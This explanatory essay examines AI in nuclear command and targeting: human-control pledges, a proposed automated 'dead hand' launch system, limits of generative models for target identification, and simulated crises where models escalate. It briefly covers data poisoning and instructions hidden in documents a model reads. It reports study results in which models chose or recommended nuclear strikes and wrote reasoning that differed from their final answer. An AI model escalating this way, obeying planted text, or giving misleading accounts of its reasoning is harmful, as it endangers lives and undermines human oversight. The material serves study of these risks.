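Suppose the United States has been fighting a nuclear-armed rival at sea for a week, using only conventional weapons. An American program that tracks missile launchers reports that the rival's mobile nuclear launchers have left their garrisons, and estimates an 85 per cent chance that they are preparing to fire. In fact, the rival has moved them into a forest to hide them because it is afraid of losing them.

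A language model condenses the night's intelligence into one page for the president. It leaves out an analyst's note that the rival moved its launchers the same way during an exercise last spring. Planning software then ranks the possible responses, with a small nuclear strike on the launchers at the top and waiting for more information near the bottom. With ten minutes to decide, the president reads the page, listens to advisers who have read the same page, and orders the strike. Officers check the codes and launch.

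The United States has kept the promise in the sentence Biden and Xi agreed to, because a human made the decision. Read literally, that sentence would also allow software to carry out the order without a launch crew. Section 1638 would rule that out, but it does not apply to the tracking program, the summary or the ranking.

The "informing and executing" wording covers all of these actions, if they count as critical. A person would have to approve the summary before it went to the president, and might remember the spring exercise and restore the note. Someone would also have to examine the 85 per cent figure, and might ask what the program had learned it from.

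The American versions of the broad wording also cover the end of a war, because they include informing decisions to stop using nuclear weapons. Suppose the rival offers a ceasefire an hour after the strike, and a filter marks the message as probable deception and puts it at the bottom of a queue. The American wording covers that filtering, but a promise about only the decision to use nuclear weapons doesn't obviously cover it.

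But even the broadly worded promise can be kept without serving its purpose. If the analyst has thirty seconds to check the page and approves it, the promise is kept because a human was in the loop, but the president still doesn't know about the exercise. The same problem arises when officers approve conventional targets from a screen.

The wording also depends on someone recognising in advance which systems inform a nuclear decision, but the tracking program in the example belongs to a conventional campaign. Shanahan warns about this kind of entanglement. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, and many more sensors and networks outside that group feed into them or could do so. Even image recognition in Project Maven, which Shanahan once ran, could amplify other errors as information passes to a president, who might not know that AI was involved.

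Shanahan considers automated launch the gravest risk but also the easiest to prohibit. Tracing the indirect influences is harder, and Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. In the example, a label at the top of the page identifying it as written by a model, with links to the original reports, would at least have given the advisers a reason to look for what was missing.

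In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. Kimball reports that in March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission. The two statements are compatible because the command does a great deal of analysis outside its nuclear command systems, though that analysis still informs decisions.

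In NSM-25, the White House (2024) expected shared, general-purpose AI to take over many jobs that agencies had given to separate specialised tools. A rule that applies only to "nuclear" software is hard to enforce if the same model summarises both shipping reports and missile movements.

One can object that the broad wording, taken seriously, would forbid too much, because satellites and radars process huge numbers of readings automatically and nobody could approve each one. Lin (2025), in *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, puts spell-checking emails at Strategic Command at one end of the range of uses and giving ChatGPT the launch codes at the other, and argues that many uses in between are harmless or even strengthen human control. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) lists some tests for safer uses: little is at stake, people have time to review the output, there are clear criteria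 for judging it, and operators can isolate the system if it fails. A program that predicts when a generator will break down meets these tests. The one-page summary fails most of them, since the stakes are enormous, the time is short, and nobody has clear criteria for what a good summary leaves out.

So "critical" has to exclude something, but governments haven't said what. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, finds limited clarity even about what states mean by "human in the loop" and "human control". Each government could usefully start by listing the kinds of output that can reach its leader in a crisis and requiring that a named person has seen the evidence behind each one.

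### The proposal for an American dead hand

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, proposed that the United States consider an automated response system. An AI system would detect an attack and direct nuclear forces according to responses the president had chosen beforehand, so no one would have to decide at the time. They argued that faster and stealthier missiles were shrinking the time between warning and impact, and that a president might soon have too little time to respond, or be killed before doing so.

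The proposal addresses a real problem. An enemy who believed a surprise attack could kill the president and keep the forces from responding would have a reason to attack, and a guaranteed response would remove that reason. The proposal's supporters could also say that a human remained in control, since the president would have made the choice earlier and more calmly.

That reply shows how broadly the narrow wording can be read. A government could claim that an automatic system respects "human control over the decision" because a president had decided in March what would happen in November. The wording in section 1638 guards better against this particular danger than the wording the two presidents agreed, because it would be harder for the government to claim that it had required "positive human actions in execution".

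Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, replied within weeks that nuclear command and control was the one area where AI gave him pause. In August 2024, General Cotton told reporters that they could visit Strategic Command and would not find a WOPR, the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the 1983 film *WarGames*.

The main argument against the proposal is that it would turn every convincing false alarm into a war. The earlier calculation used two independent sensors, each of which gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. A system that fired whenever both gave an alarm would have about a 1.8 per cent chance of starting a war by mistake over 50 years. If the second sensor repeated one in 100 of the first one's false alarms, the chance would rise to about 18 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show how much a small shared fault matters when nobody can stop to question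 an alarm. If people made the decision, the same double alarms would be frightening but would probably not lead to a launch.

Designers could add conditions, such as requiring the system to act only after confirmed nuclear explosions on American soil. That would greatly reduce the risk of error, but speed would then mostly be unnecessary, because a successor could still order submarines to retaliate hours or days later. The United States would do better to spend the money on protecting successors and their communications, which deters the same enemy and keeps the chance to discover a mistake.

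### Can anyone check?

Governments can use satellites to count one another's missile silos, but not to check whether a computer in a bunker needs an officer's approval before acting. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* concludes that agreements to limit AI in this field are unlikely, because checking compliance would remain daunting even with highly intrusive inspections. The Federation of American Scientists likewise warns that countries may have no way to verify human control of each other's weapons.

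These promises are hard to verify. The human approval step may be a single software setting that engineers could change the day after inspectors left. Inspectors who examined the code closely enough to confirm that the step was there would also learn how to attack the system, so no government would let them in.

This objection is stronger against some promises than others. A country gains very little by secretly letting a machine launch its nuclear weapons, because a malfunction would harm that country most, and leaders generally guard their control over these weapons closely. A promise to leave the launch decision to humans therefore needs almost no outside enforcement. The exception is a government that fears an enemy could kill its leaders in a first strike, as Soviet planners did when they built Perimeter.

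The promise about informing nuclear decisions has no such protection. A government could break it without meaning to, because each new program that saves an analyst an hour looks sensible. A government that believes its rival is moving faster will also be reluctant to slow down. Verification would be most useful for this broad promise, which is also the hardest to verify.

Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but clearly insufficient and proposes "firebreaks", built-in barriers that stop any action leading to nuclear use until a human approves it. One would keep the AI that helps with early warning physically disconnected from launch systems. Another would ban AI-assisted software from selecting nuclear targets. Inspectors could verify a physical disconnection more easily than they could verify software, although they would still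 need access to the site. Disconnection would not have helped in the invented crisis, where the software could affect the missiles only through a president who believed what was on the page.

A more ambitious idea, in War on the Rocks, an American defence website, is to set a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch and hold every state to it. This limit would cover all causes, including subtle errors that spread while humans remain in the loop. But states could not show compliance from experience alone. If the limit were one accidental launch in 10,000 years, a country would need about 30,000 years without an accident to be 95 per cent confident that its system met it. Engineers would instead have to estimate the risk from the system's parts, and the part they understand least is how a frightened person reacts to high-confidence output from a machine.

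Even an unverifiable promise has some use inside the government that makes it. Officers can cite it when a contractor offers to remove an approval step, and legislators can ask the head of Strategic Command which assessments reach the president without anyone checking their sources. The General Assembly asked nuclear-armed states to share this kind of information voluntarily, without compromising their security. The United States could publish its answer without waiting for Russia or China, because describing who checks a briefing reveals much less than releasing the code that helped write it.

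## Why generative AI is judged unfit to identify targets

Identifying a target means determining whether an object is, for example, a missile launcher, a bakery van or a school. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) reports that the US military has used machine vision in the targeting cycle since 2021 and describes large language models as a relatively recent addition. Several experts think these models should not be used to identify targets.

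### Who says so and who disagrees

Heidy Khlaaf makes the broadest objection. Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, and has led safety audits of AI systems. In a 2026 statement, Khlaaf called generative AI "a flawed and inaccurate technology" and opposed using it for targeting in autonomous weapons or decision support. Khlaaf told PBS that, given their accuracy, these systems "shouldn't be near any sort of targeting at all".

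Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, does not oppose military AI, which gives his objection extra weight. In September 2025 he wrote that even the most advanced language models were "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. In a 2026 post, which the AI critic Gary Marcus reprinted in *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*, he said that no language model "in its current form" belonged in a fully autonomous lethal weapon. Both statements leave open the use of better models, and of current models for less critical work.

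Mishra and Reiner (2025) stop short of calling generative AI unfit in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They say that the AI now entering nuclear command systems is narrow, meaning engineers build each program for one task, and that planners have preferred systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable. A language model would have trouble meeting that standard, but so would many image classifiers, and Mishra and Reiner say computer vision already helps to monitor mobile launchers.

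Serving American officials do not appear to have said publicly that generative AI is unfit to identify targets. When General Cotton led US Strategic Command, he told senators that the command needed data scientists to help bring machine learning into its nuclear systems. He didn't say which kinds of model he meant.

Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* that the main failure in AI targeting is oversight, not technology. They argue that armies formally keep a human in the loop, but incentives, automation bias and political pressure undermine that person's review. If they are right, excluding language models would leave much of the danger in place, because a hurried officer can approve a classifier's mistakes as easily as a language model's.

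### A score and a sentence

An image classifier might give a picture a score of 0.87 for "launcher", which is not necessarily the probability that the label is right. Testers can measure how often scores near 0.87 are correct by running the program on 10,000 pictures whose contents they already know. They can also count the launchers it missed and the trucks it wrongly flagged, then choose a score threshold for reporting a launcher. Raising the threshold gives fewer false reports but more missed launchers. Because the program performs the same task on every picture, the test results should hold in use as long as the new pictures resemble the test pictures.

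A language model breaks text into short pieces and calculates a probability for every piece that might come next. It picks one, often with some randomness, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Models that accept pictures convert each image into numbers and process them alongside the words. The probabilities depend on the whole input, including the wording of the question. A model asked "What is this vehicle?" may give a different answer about the same image than if it were asked "Intelligence reports launchers in this forest. Is this one of them?"

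If the model's output includes a claim of 95 per cent confidence, that figure is also generated text. It may be accurate, but nobody can know without testing it. The AI Now Institute quotes Khlaaf as saying that "AI outputs are not facts; they're predictions". The same is true of the outputs of classifiers and weather forecasts, and a prediction is useful to people who know how often such predictions come true.

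An army could measure a language model's error rate by freezing the version and settings, asking one fixed question about every picture, accepting only "launcher", "not a launcher" or "unsure" as answers, and testing the model on pictures whose contents are already known. Engineers could also remove the randomness, so that the same input always gave the same output. But the measured rate would apply only to that question, and the main reason to buy a language model instead of a classifier is that officers can ask it anything.

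### Fifty launchers among 100,000 objects

Suppose satellites and drones have photographed 100,000 objects in a region, of which 50 are mobile missile launchers. A detector that finds 95 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else will report 47 or 48 real launchers and about 1,000 other objects. Fewer than 5 per cent of its reports will be right.

A commander who knows these figures can still make good use of the detector. Nobody should fire at an object just because it is on the list, but the list leaves analysts about 1,050 objects to examine instead of 100,000, and it omits only two or three launchers. A second detector with the same error rates could narrow the list further. If its errors were unrelated to the first one's, both would report about 45 launchers and 10 other objects, so 82 per cent of their joint reports would be right. If it repeated half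 of the first one's false reports, only about 8 per cent of the joint reports would be right.

A commander can't do any of these calculations without a measured error rate. The detector below always finds 95 per cent of the launchers, and only its false-positive rate changes.

| Other objects wrongly flagged | False reports | Reports that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | About 100 | 32 per cent |
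| 1 per cent | About 1,000 | 4.5 per cent |
| 5 per cent | About 5,000 | 0.9 per cent |

Any single entry would look the same on a screen in all three cases, particularly if a language model had written a fluent paragraph about it. But a third of the entries on one commander's list would be launchers, compared with fewer than one in 100 on another's.

Khlaaf argues that a model too unreliable for an autonomous weapon must also be too unreliable for decision support, because often the only difference between the two is a person prone to automation bias. This follows only if that person doesn't check the model's output properly. The 1 per cent detector would be a disaster in an autonomous weapon, but it would help analysts who checked each report against other evidence. With so many reports to check, it is reasonable to fear that they wouldn't do so properly. In another comment relayed by the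 AI Now Institute, Khlaaf calls speed "a cover for indiscriminate targeting" when the models are so inaccurate.

### Hallucination

Leading models differ widely in how often they answer when they should decline. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, asks each one 3,000 factual questions on subjects such as law, health and engineering. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* counts the share it answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all, and calls this the hallucination rate. In the fall of 2026 the rate was 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

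The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, so a rate of 59 per cent doesn't mean that 59 per cent of its answers are false. If two models each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, one with a 59 per cent rate gives 177 wrong answers on the remaining 300, and one with a 4 per cent rate gives 12. About a fifth of the first model's answers are then wrong, compared with fewer than 2 per cent of the second's.

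A model can get most questions right and still tend to give wrong answers when it could decline. GPT-6.2 Astra comes second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in the share of questions it gets right. Fable gets 79 per cent right, and its net score of 67, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, implies that it answers about 12 per cent wrongly, more than half of the questions it doesn't get right. A low rate of wrong answers among those questions doesn't prove knowledge either, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates on the list, at 8 per cent.

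The test requires models to answer factual questions from memory and contains no drone footage, so it can't show how often a model would mistake a truck for a launcher. It is more relevant to the written side of targeting, where an officer might ask which unit occupies a depot when no record contains the answer. One model would usually decline to name a unit, while another would more often than not invent a plausible one.

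An army also can't rely on a single published figure. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2 per cent, which the company later changed. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51 per cent for the same model. The figures probably differ so much because they were based on different questions and ways of counting, so an army would need a rate for the questions its own analysts ask.

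### Weak visual perception

The best current evidence on how reliably these models read pictures comes from *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google study (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026). It gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The study grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and ran each question six times. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86 per cent when a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each.

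Mistakes in reading images accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path, at 31 per cent, and miscounting objects, at 23 per cent. In 16 per cent of the failed cases, the mistake involved an object partly hidden or overlapped by another. Launchers under trees and camouflage nets are also partly hidden, although the study did not test such cases.

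Giving a model more time to reason helps much less with pictures than with text. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high, its consistent success rose from 55 to 98 per cent on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67 to 70 per cent on vision tasks. If a model misreads an image, any further reasoning starts from that mistake.

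The models also rarely expressed doubt when they failed. An AI judge found doubt in 19 per cent of the failed cases, and a second judge found it in 13 per cent. Anthropic's models hedged far more often than OpenAI's when they were wrong, but Kelly and colleagues didn't count hedges in correct answers, so we can't tell whose hedging is the better sign of an error.

None of this gives an error rate for targeting. The questions use ordinary pictures, and each group began with one that at least one model had already got wrong, which makes the models look worse than they would on a random sample. The models also had no tools, while a military product could zoom in or use a specialised detector. Models did worse on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that people can solve. The best of eight models scored only 65.6 per cent, even with three tries at each question.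 The gap between the two results shows how much scores depend on which pictures the testers choose. Both studies show that a model can write like an expert and still fail to see something a child could see.

### Sensitivity to wording

Within each group of four variants, Kelly and colleagues changed names, the order of clauses or details of a picture while keeping the task equally hard. Among the 12 best models, 61 to 85 per cent of the groups with any failure had failures on just one variant, and the model solved the other three every time. Failing one variant was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others. So the models usually had the ability, and a tester who tried only one version could easily have missed the problem.

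About half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model always got wrong, and the other half from questions that it got right on only some attempts. An army could deal with much of the inconsistency on the second kind by asking each question several times and taking the most common answer. This wouldn't help with questions the model always gets wrong, and might make matters worse, since an officer who sees the same wrong answer five times will probably trust it more.

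Checking a model's answer with another company's model is less reliable than it sounds, because both can make the same mistake. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused few failures. If a second model misreads the same partly hidden truck, it repeats the first model's error, just as a second detector can repeat the first one's false reports.

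Kelly and colleagues also found that in 8 per cent of wrong answers, the model had answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, or had accepted a false premise. The question "Which of these trucks is carrying the missile?" has a false premise if none of them is. An officer under pressure could easily ask a generative model that, but a classifier that scores each truck separately would never receive the question.

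### Deceptive and poisoned data

Enemies have always tried to fool the people who look for targets, and they can fool any kind of software too. A plywood decoy launcher may deceive a classifier, a language model and a human analyst. Hays warns that an adversary could also poison a nuclear warning system's training data or manipulate the data that allies share. AI could then spread false positives from one country's system to another's.

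Language models give adversaries another way to deceive a military, because the models read text and anyone can write text. Shanahan expects adversaries to use language models to produce tailored disinformation that distorts strategic warning indicators, and to fake audio or video of leaders. A model that summarises thousands of intercepted messages might repeat a planted story that appears in fifty of them. Enemies can also hide instructions to the model in a document they expect it to read. Tricking a classifier usually requires changing what the camera sees, which takes more effort than posting text online.

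Models don't steadily become less vulnerable to deliberate attack as they improve. A better model may resist known attacks, but the enemy can use better models too, and will save a new attack for when it matters. Mishra and Reiner list resistance to deliberate attack among the technical problems that may take longer to solve for military use.

### Scarce nuclear data

Mishra and Reiner also note that developers have far less military data than commercial data for training AI. Nuclear data are scarcer still. There are millions of photographs of ordinary trucks, while a country may have a few hundred mobile launchers and try hard to hide them. Nobody has recordings of a large nuclear attack.

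A language model has learned from so much general material that it may be able to describe an unusual vehicle from a few examples or a written description, whereas a classifier would need hundreds of examples. But the shortage of examples makes both hard to test. If testers have pictures of 50 different launchers and the software finds 48, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 87 to 99 per cent. Fifty pictures of the same launcher would give even less information about that rate.

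Developers can create artificial pictures of launchers when they have too few real ones. These pictures help with training, but good test results on them are weak evidence that the software can identify real launchers, because it may have learned only what artificial ones look like.

### Answers that are hard to trace

A language model can give an officer reasons for flagging a truck, which a classifier usually can't, but those reasons may not be what produced the answer. Among 132 failures on simple text procedures in the Google study, most by small models, the model worked out the correct result step by step in 42 cases and then wrote down a different one, so an officer who read only the steps would have approved a wrong answer.

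A model's sources are easier to check than its reasoning. Mishra and Reiner describe systems that retrieve documents and base their answers on them, which reduces hallucination. If an answer links to an intercept and a dated photograph, an analyst can open both. This is a large improvement on an unsupported paragraph, but the links don't show what the model left out or whether a source is out of date, as the database entry for the school in Minab apparently was.

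Khlaaf doubts that people who double-check a model's work will catch every mistake. In a news article that the AI Now Institute reposted, Khlaaf says that a human in the loop "is not always a meaningful mitigation". That is surely right when a model summarizes thousands of reports, which nobody has time to reread, but it is less convincing when the model makes one claim about one building, with the photograph attached.

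### Tests that do not match use

Opinio Juris argues that what matters is whether a system is fit for its purpose in the conditions where people use it. General tests of knowledge and vision can't show this because they leave out bad weather, the enemy and tired crews. Companies' own demonstrations can be even less informative.

In November 2024, The Intercept showed specialists an advertisement for Defense Llama, a chatbot that the American company Scale AI had built from Meta's Llama 3 model. The advertisement showed the chatbot suggesting guided bombs to destroy a concrete building while minimising harm to people nearby. Trevor Ball, a former US Army bomb disposal technician, said that the answer misidentified a warhead and wrongly implied that the United States had a 500-pound bunker-busting bomb. Another specialist, N.R. Jenzen-Jones, said that an untrained user would be less likely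 to question such details.

Scale replied that it was ridiculous to judge the finished product, which it had trained on relevant material, by an invented example on a website. The reply is fair. The advertisement also concerned the choice of weapon, not the identity of a target, and it comes from a model that is now two years old. But the reply strengthens the case for testing, because buyers who can't judge the product by the company's own example need results from the version their troops will use.

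Those results go out of date quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. By the end of a six-month military test, the maker would already have replaced the model, possibly more than once. An army can keep the old version, and probably should for targeting, but it then gives up the improvements that supporters of the technology are counting on.

Newer or larger models aren't always more dependable. In the Google study, the mid-range Gemini 4 Neon was more consistent than the flagship Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by less than 7 percentage points on single tries, but by 29 when the models had to be right every time.

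### What better models would change

Some of the critics' evidence is already out of date. In November 2025, even the best models gave barely more right answers than wrong ones on Artificial Analysis's knowledge test (Artificial Analysis, 2025). By the spring of 2026, the top net score was 33, on an earlier version of the firm's rankings. Fable now scores 67, about twice that, on a version of the test from which the firm has removed questions that had become too easy. Khlaaf states that these models hallucinate "often at a rate of 50% accuracy". That figure was close to the best model's 57 per cent on those hard questions in the spring, but it is well below today's 79 per cent.

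Khlaaf also thought language models unlikely to solve problems unlike those in their training data. Mathematics has since provided a counterexample, with AI helping to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. But a computer can check every step of a formal proof, so a model can make a thousand bad attempts and keep the one that passes. No program can check in the same way whether a blurred shape under a net is a launcher, so in targeting someone has to recognise the wrong identifications without such a test.

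Hallucination seems to be the objection that progress can reduce most. Gemini 4 Argon shows that a leading model can decline to answer instead of guessing, and linked sources make the remaining fabrications easier to catch. Khlaaf calls hallucination an inherent property of models that work with probabilities. Developers may never eliminate it, but armies already use classifiers, which also make errors. Armies need an error rate that has been measured and is low enough for the task.

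People also do worse in the comparison than critics tend to assume. On the 136 original questions that Kelly and colleagues kept, individual volunteers working without time pressure or tools were right 91 per cent of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98 per cent on the full set. The selection favoured people, because the researchers kept only questions that at least three of four people had solved and that some model had failed. People invented facts too, and three of four volunteers named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened.

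A trained imagery analyst would do better than a volunteer on pictures of launchers, at least at the start of a shift. After examining 800 trucks over ten hours, the analyst may well do worse than the software. For an army, the most useful finding is that people and models fail on different things. The volunteers did best on visual questions and worst on mathematics and reasoning, while the models did the reverse. An analyst and a model examining the same picture are therefore likely to catch more of each other's errors than two models would, but only if the analyst commits to an answer before seeing the model's.

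A sensible product would also use a specialised detector with a measured error rate to examine the pictures, and a language model to gather the related reports and draft a description. The draft should show the detector's score unchanged, because changing "possible launcher, 0.6" to "a launcher" would remove the only number that testers had checked. Most of the objections about poor image recognition and inconsistent wording would then no longer apply to the identification itself, though they would still apply to the description.

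Progress does much less to fix the shortage of evidence. In the launcher example, for 90 per cent of the reports to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about five of the 99,950 other objects, roughly 200 times fewer than the 1 per cent detector. To be 95 per cent confident that it had reached that level, testers would need to run it on about 57,000 known objects, in the same kind of terrain and weather, without any false reports. An army could perhaps do this for trucks in open country, but not for an enemy's nuclear forces in wartime, when the launchers would be using hiding places and decoys that nobody had photographed before.

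A model that identified nuclear targets more accurately would create its own danger, because a rival would have better grounds to fear, as Shanahan warns, that it could lose its means of retaliation.

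## How language models behave in simulated nuclear crises

A language model can influence a nuclear crisis even if it identifies no targets, because staff can ask it what their government should do next. Researchers study how models might answer by putting them in charge of countries in simulated crises. In the best-known recent study, at least one side crossed the threshold for nuclear use in 95 per cent of games. In a newer study, models chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of their answers. Both studies included OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

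### How a simulation works

A program assigns a model a country to lead, describes a crisis and lists the actions the model can take. The model picks one and usually explains why. The program then works out the consequences, adds them to the history and starts the next turn. Researchers score each action by how far it escalates the conflict.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues built an early simulation of this kind in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). Copies of one model led eight countries through 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack, and a language model wrote up the results for the next day. Elbaum and Panter, who later reran the game, explain in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) that the actions' escalation scores ranged from −2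 for a step such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. Thirty such steps therefore cancel out one nuclear attack, so an average score is a poor guide to whether any country launched one.

Rivera and colleagues tested five models from three starting situations, ten times each. All five escalated, but nuclear attacks were rare. GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained on human feedback, was the most aggressive.

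*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated two-move crisis between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers had them act out a discussion among the players or simply state a decision. Developers have long since replaced the models in both studies, so the studies now matter mainly for their methods.

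### Payne's tournament

The study *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) made headlines in February. Payne, a professor at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

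Each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, then forecast the opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. Both sides moved at once, so neither could see the other's choice before making its own.

The menu had 30 options. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their starting positions. Eleven were diplomatic, economic or conventional military steps, and ten were nuclear. The models read only descriptions, but the program gave each option a hidden number from −95 to 1,000. The side whose option had the higher number gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a lead of five points won the game.

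Payne counts any action at 450 or above on the menu as nuclear use. By that count, at least one side used nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, and in 16 a side at least threatened the other's cities. A full attack on the enemy's capital and population happened three times, and Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, but the program's accident rule, which sometimes moves a nuclear action one to three steps up the menu, raised it to a full attack. No model chose a concession, even when losing.

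### What the 95 per cent counts

The 95 per cent figure is an upper limit on the share of games that included a nuclear attack. Two of the options above 450 are threats, one to destroy cities and one a final warning, so a model that jumped straight to either would count as having used nuclear weapons. A model that only moved its weapons forward, at 175, would also count if an accident pushed it up three steps. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* describes the models as threatening nuclear strikes in 95 per cent of scenarios, which is a weaker claim than saying they carried them out. But Payne quotes enough of the models' reasoning to show that they often chose to strike.

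The 95 per cent figure also covers whole games, and a long game gives the players many chances to use nuclear weapons. An average game had about 16 turns and so about 31 choices. If models chose nuclear use just 2 per cent of the time, nearly half of such games would still include it. Payne lists 28 choices of 450 or more made before a game's final turn, out of about 650 choices in the whole tournament. Final turns can add at most 42. If the list is complete, the models chose nuclear use between 4 and 11 per cent of the time, which is still alarming but much lower than 95 per cent.

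The simulation's rules gave the models reasons to escalate. Models that conceded tended to lose territory, and the scoring did not penalize civilian deaths. A threat against cities counted as only 350 until a player had crossed the 450 line, and in full after that. The models couldn't see these numbers, but they could see how territory changed after every turn.

Some of the scenarios also encouraged nuclear use. In the one where Gemini chose all-out war, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action".

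GPT-5.2 was the most sensitive to the scenario. It crossed the nuclear line in one of six cases without a deadline and in all eight with one, counting both sides of the game it played against itself. If deadlines made no difference, a split this lopsided would occur by chance only about three times in 1,000, so the effect is probably real despite the tiny sample. But each deadline came with a particular story, such as a looming coup or a race for minerals, and Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate their effects.

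### Other games, other answers

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) expected the same escalation but didn't see it at first. Their AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute, set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of picking from a menu. The players found ways out of the crisis, even after League and Dawson gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only when that side was explicitly told to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suspect that the game's objectives cause escalation, rather than anything in the models. But they ran each version only a few times, and they can't tell whether their early games were calmer than Payne's because the players had no assigned goals or because they had no menu of moves.

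In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) blame the models' escalation on their training texts. Strategists have written much about threats and resolve but little about how to accept defeat, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. The training texts and the game's incentives may both contribute, since a model could learn many arguments for escalation and use them only when a game rewards winning.

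Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models on a single decision, running each model 30 times per condition. The model advises a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest with an opponent that has no nuclear weapons. Launching always wins, nobody can retaliate, and the prompt doesn't mention civilians or ethics. With English prompts, five of the models launched in 79 to 100 per cent of runs, even when their side was already winning easily. Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90 per cent of runs when that was the only way to win, and never otherwise.

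The wording of the prompt strongly affected how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched. When its side was already winning, it launched in 40 per cent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Adding an instruction to the English prompt to do all its reasoning in English raised the rate to 93 per cent. When the added instruction specified Japanese instead, the rate was 37 per cent.

Elbaum and Panter made a small model, Mistral-7B, less aggressive by having it write out its thoughts on de-escalation before acting, which added fewer than 50 words to the prompt. Over ten runs, the average escalation score fell by 57 per cent, and nuclear actions fell from about six to none. They conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature. That conclusion seems too quick after a test of one model, and an impatient officer can just as easily write a prompt that makes a model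 more aggressive.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, ran the largest study, which asked models for recommendations instead of having them play out a crisis. The researchers, from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country and the framing, and put every question to eight models five times, which produced 380,560 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. Each model recommended using nuclear force in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and threatening to use it in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

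The answers also varied between runs. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent it chose a nuclear option in some runs but not others. Models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Part of that difference may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear doctrines.

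Jensen and colleagues also tested the effect of the menu by letting models, in a small sample, reject the listed options and write their own. Models did so in 40 of 136 answers, and only one of those proposals had a nuclear element. Most of the 40 concerned arms control and similar topics, so this is weak evidence about crises, but it fits the calm start to League and Dawson's free-form games.

GPT-5.2 launched in every English run of Touchent's contest and crossed the nuclear threshold in every one of Payne's deadline games, but it almost never recommended nuclear use in tests by Jensen and colleagues. Differences in set-up must explain most of that variation. As with a person, it makes little sense to ask how often GPT-5.2 "uses nuclear weapons" without describing the situation.

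### The missing human players

A high rate of nuclear use by models would mean less if people did the same under the same rules. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of graduate students in four crisis exercises, including one on Taiwan and one on the Arctic. The models matched the students' choices 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Each question had three to six options, so random guessing would match roughly 17 to 33 per cent of the time, about the same as the models' second-round rate. Both the models and the students chose harsher actions as the exercises went on.

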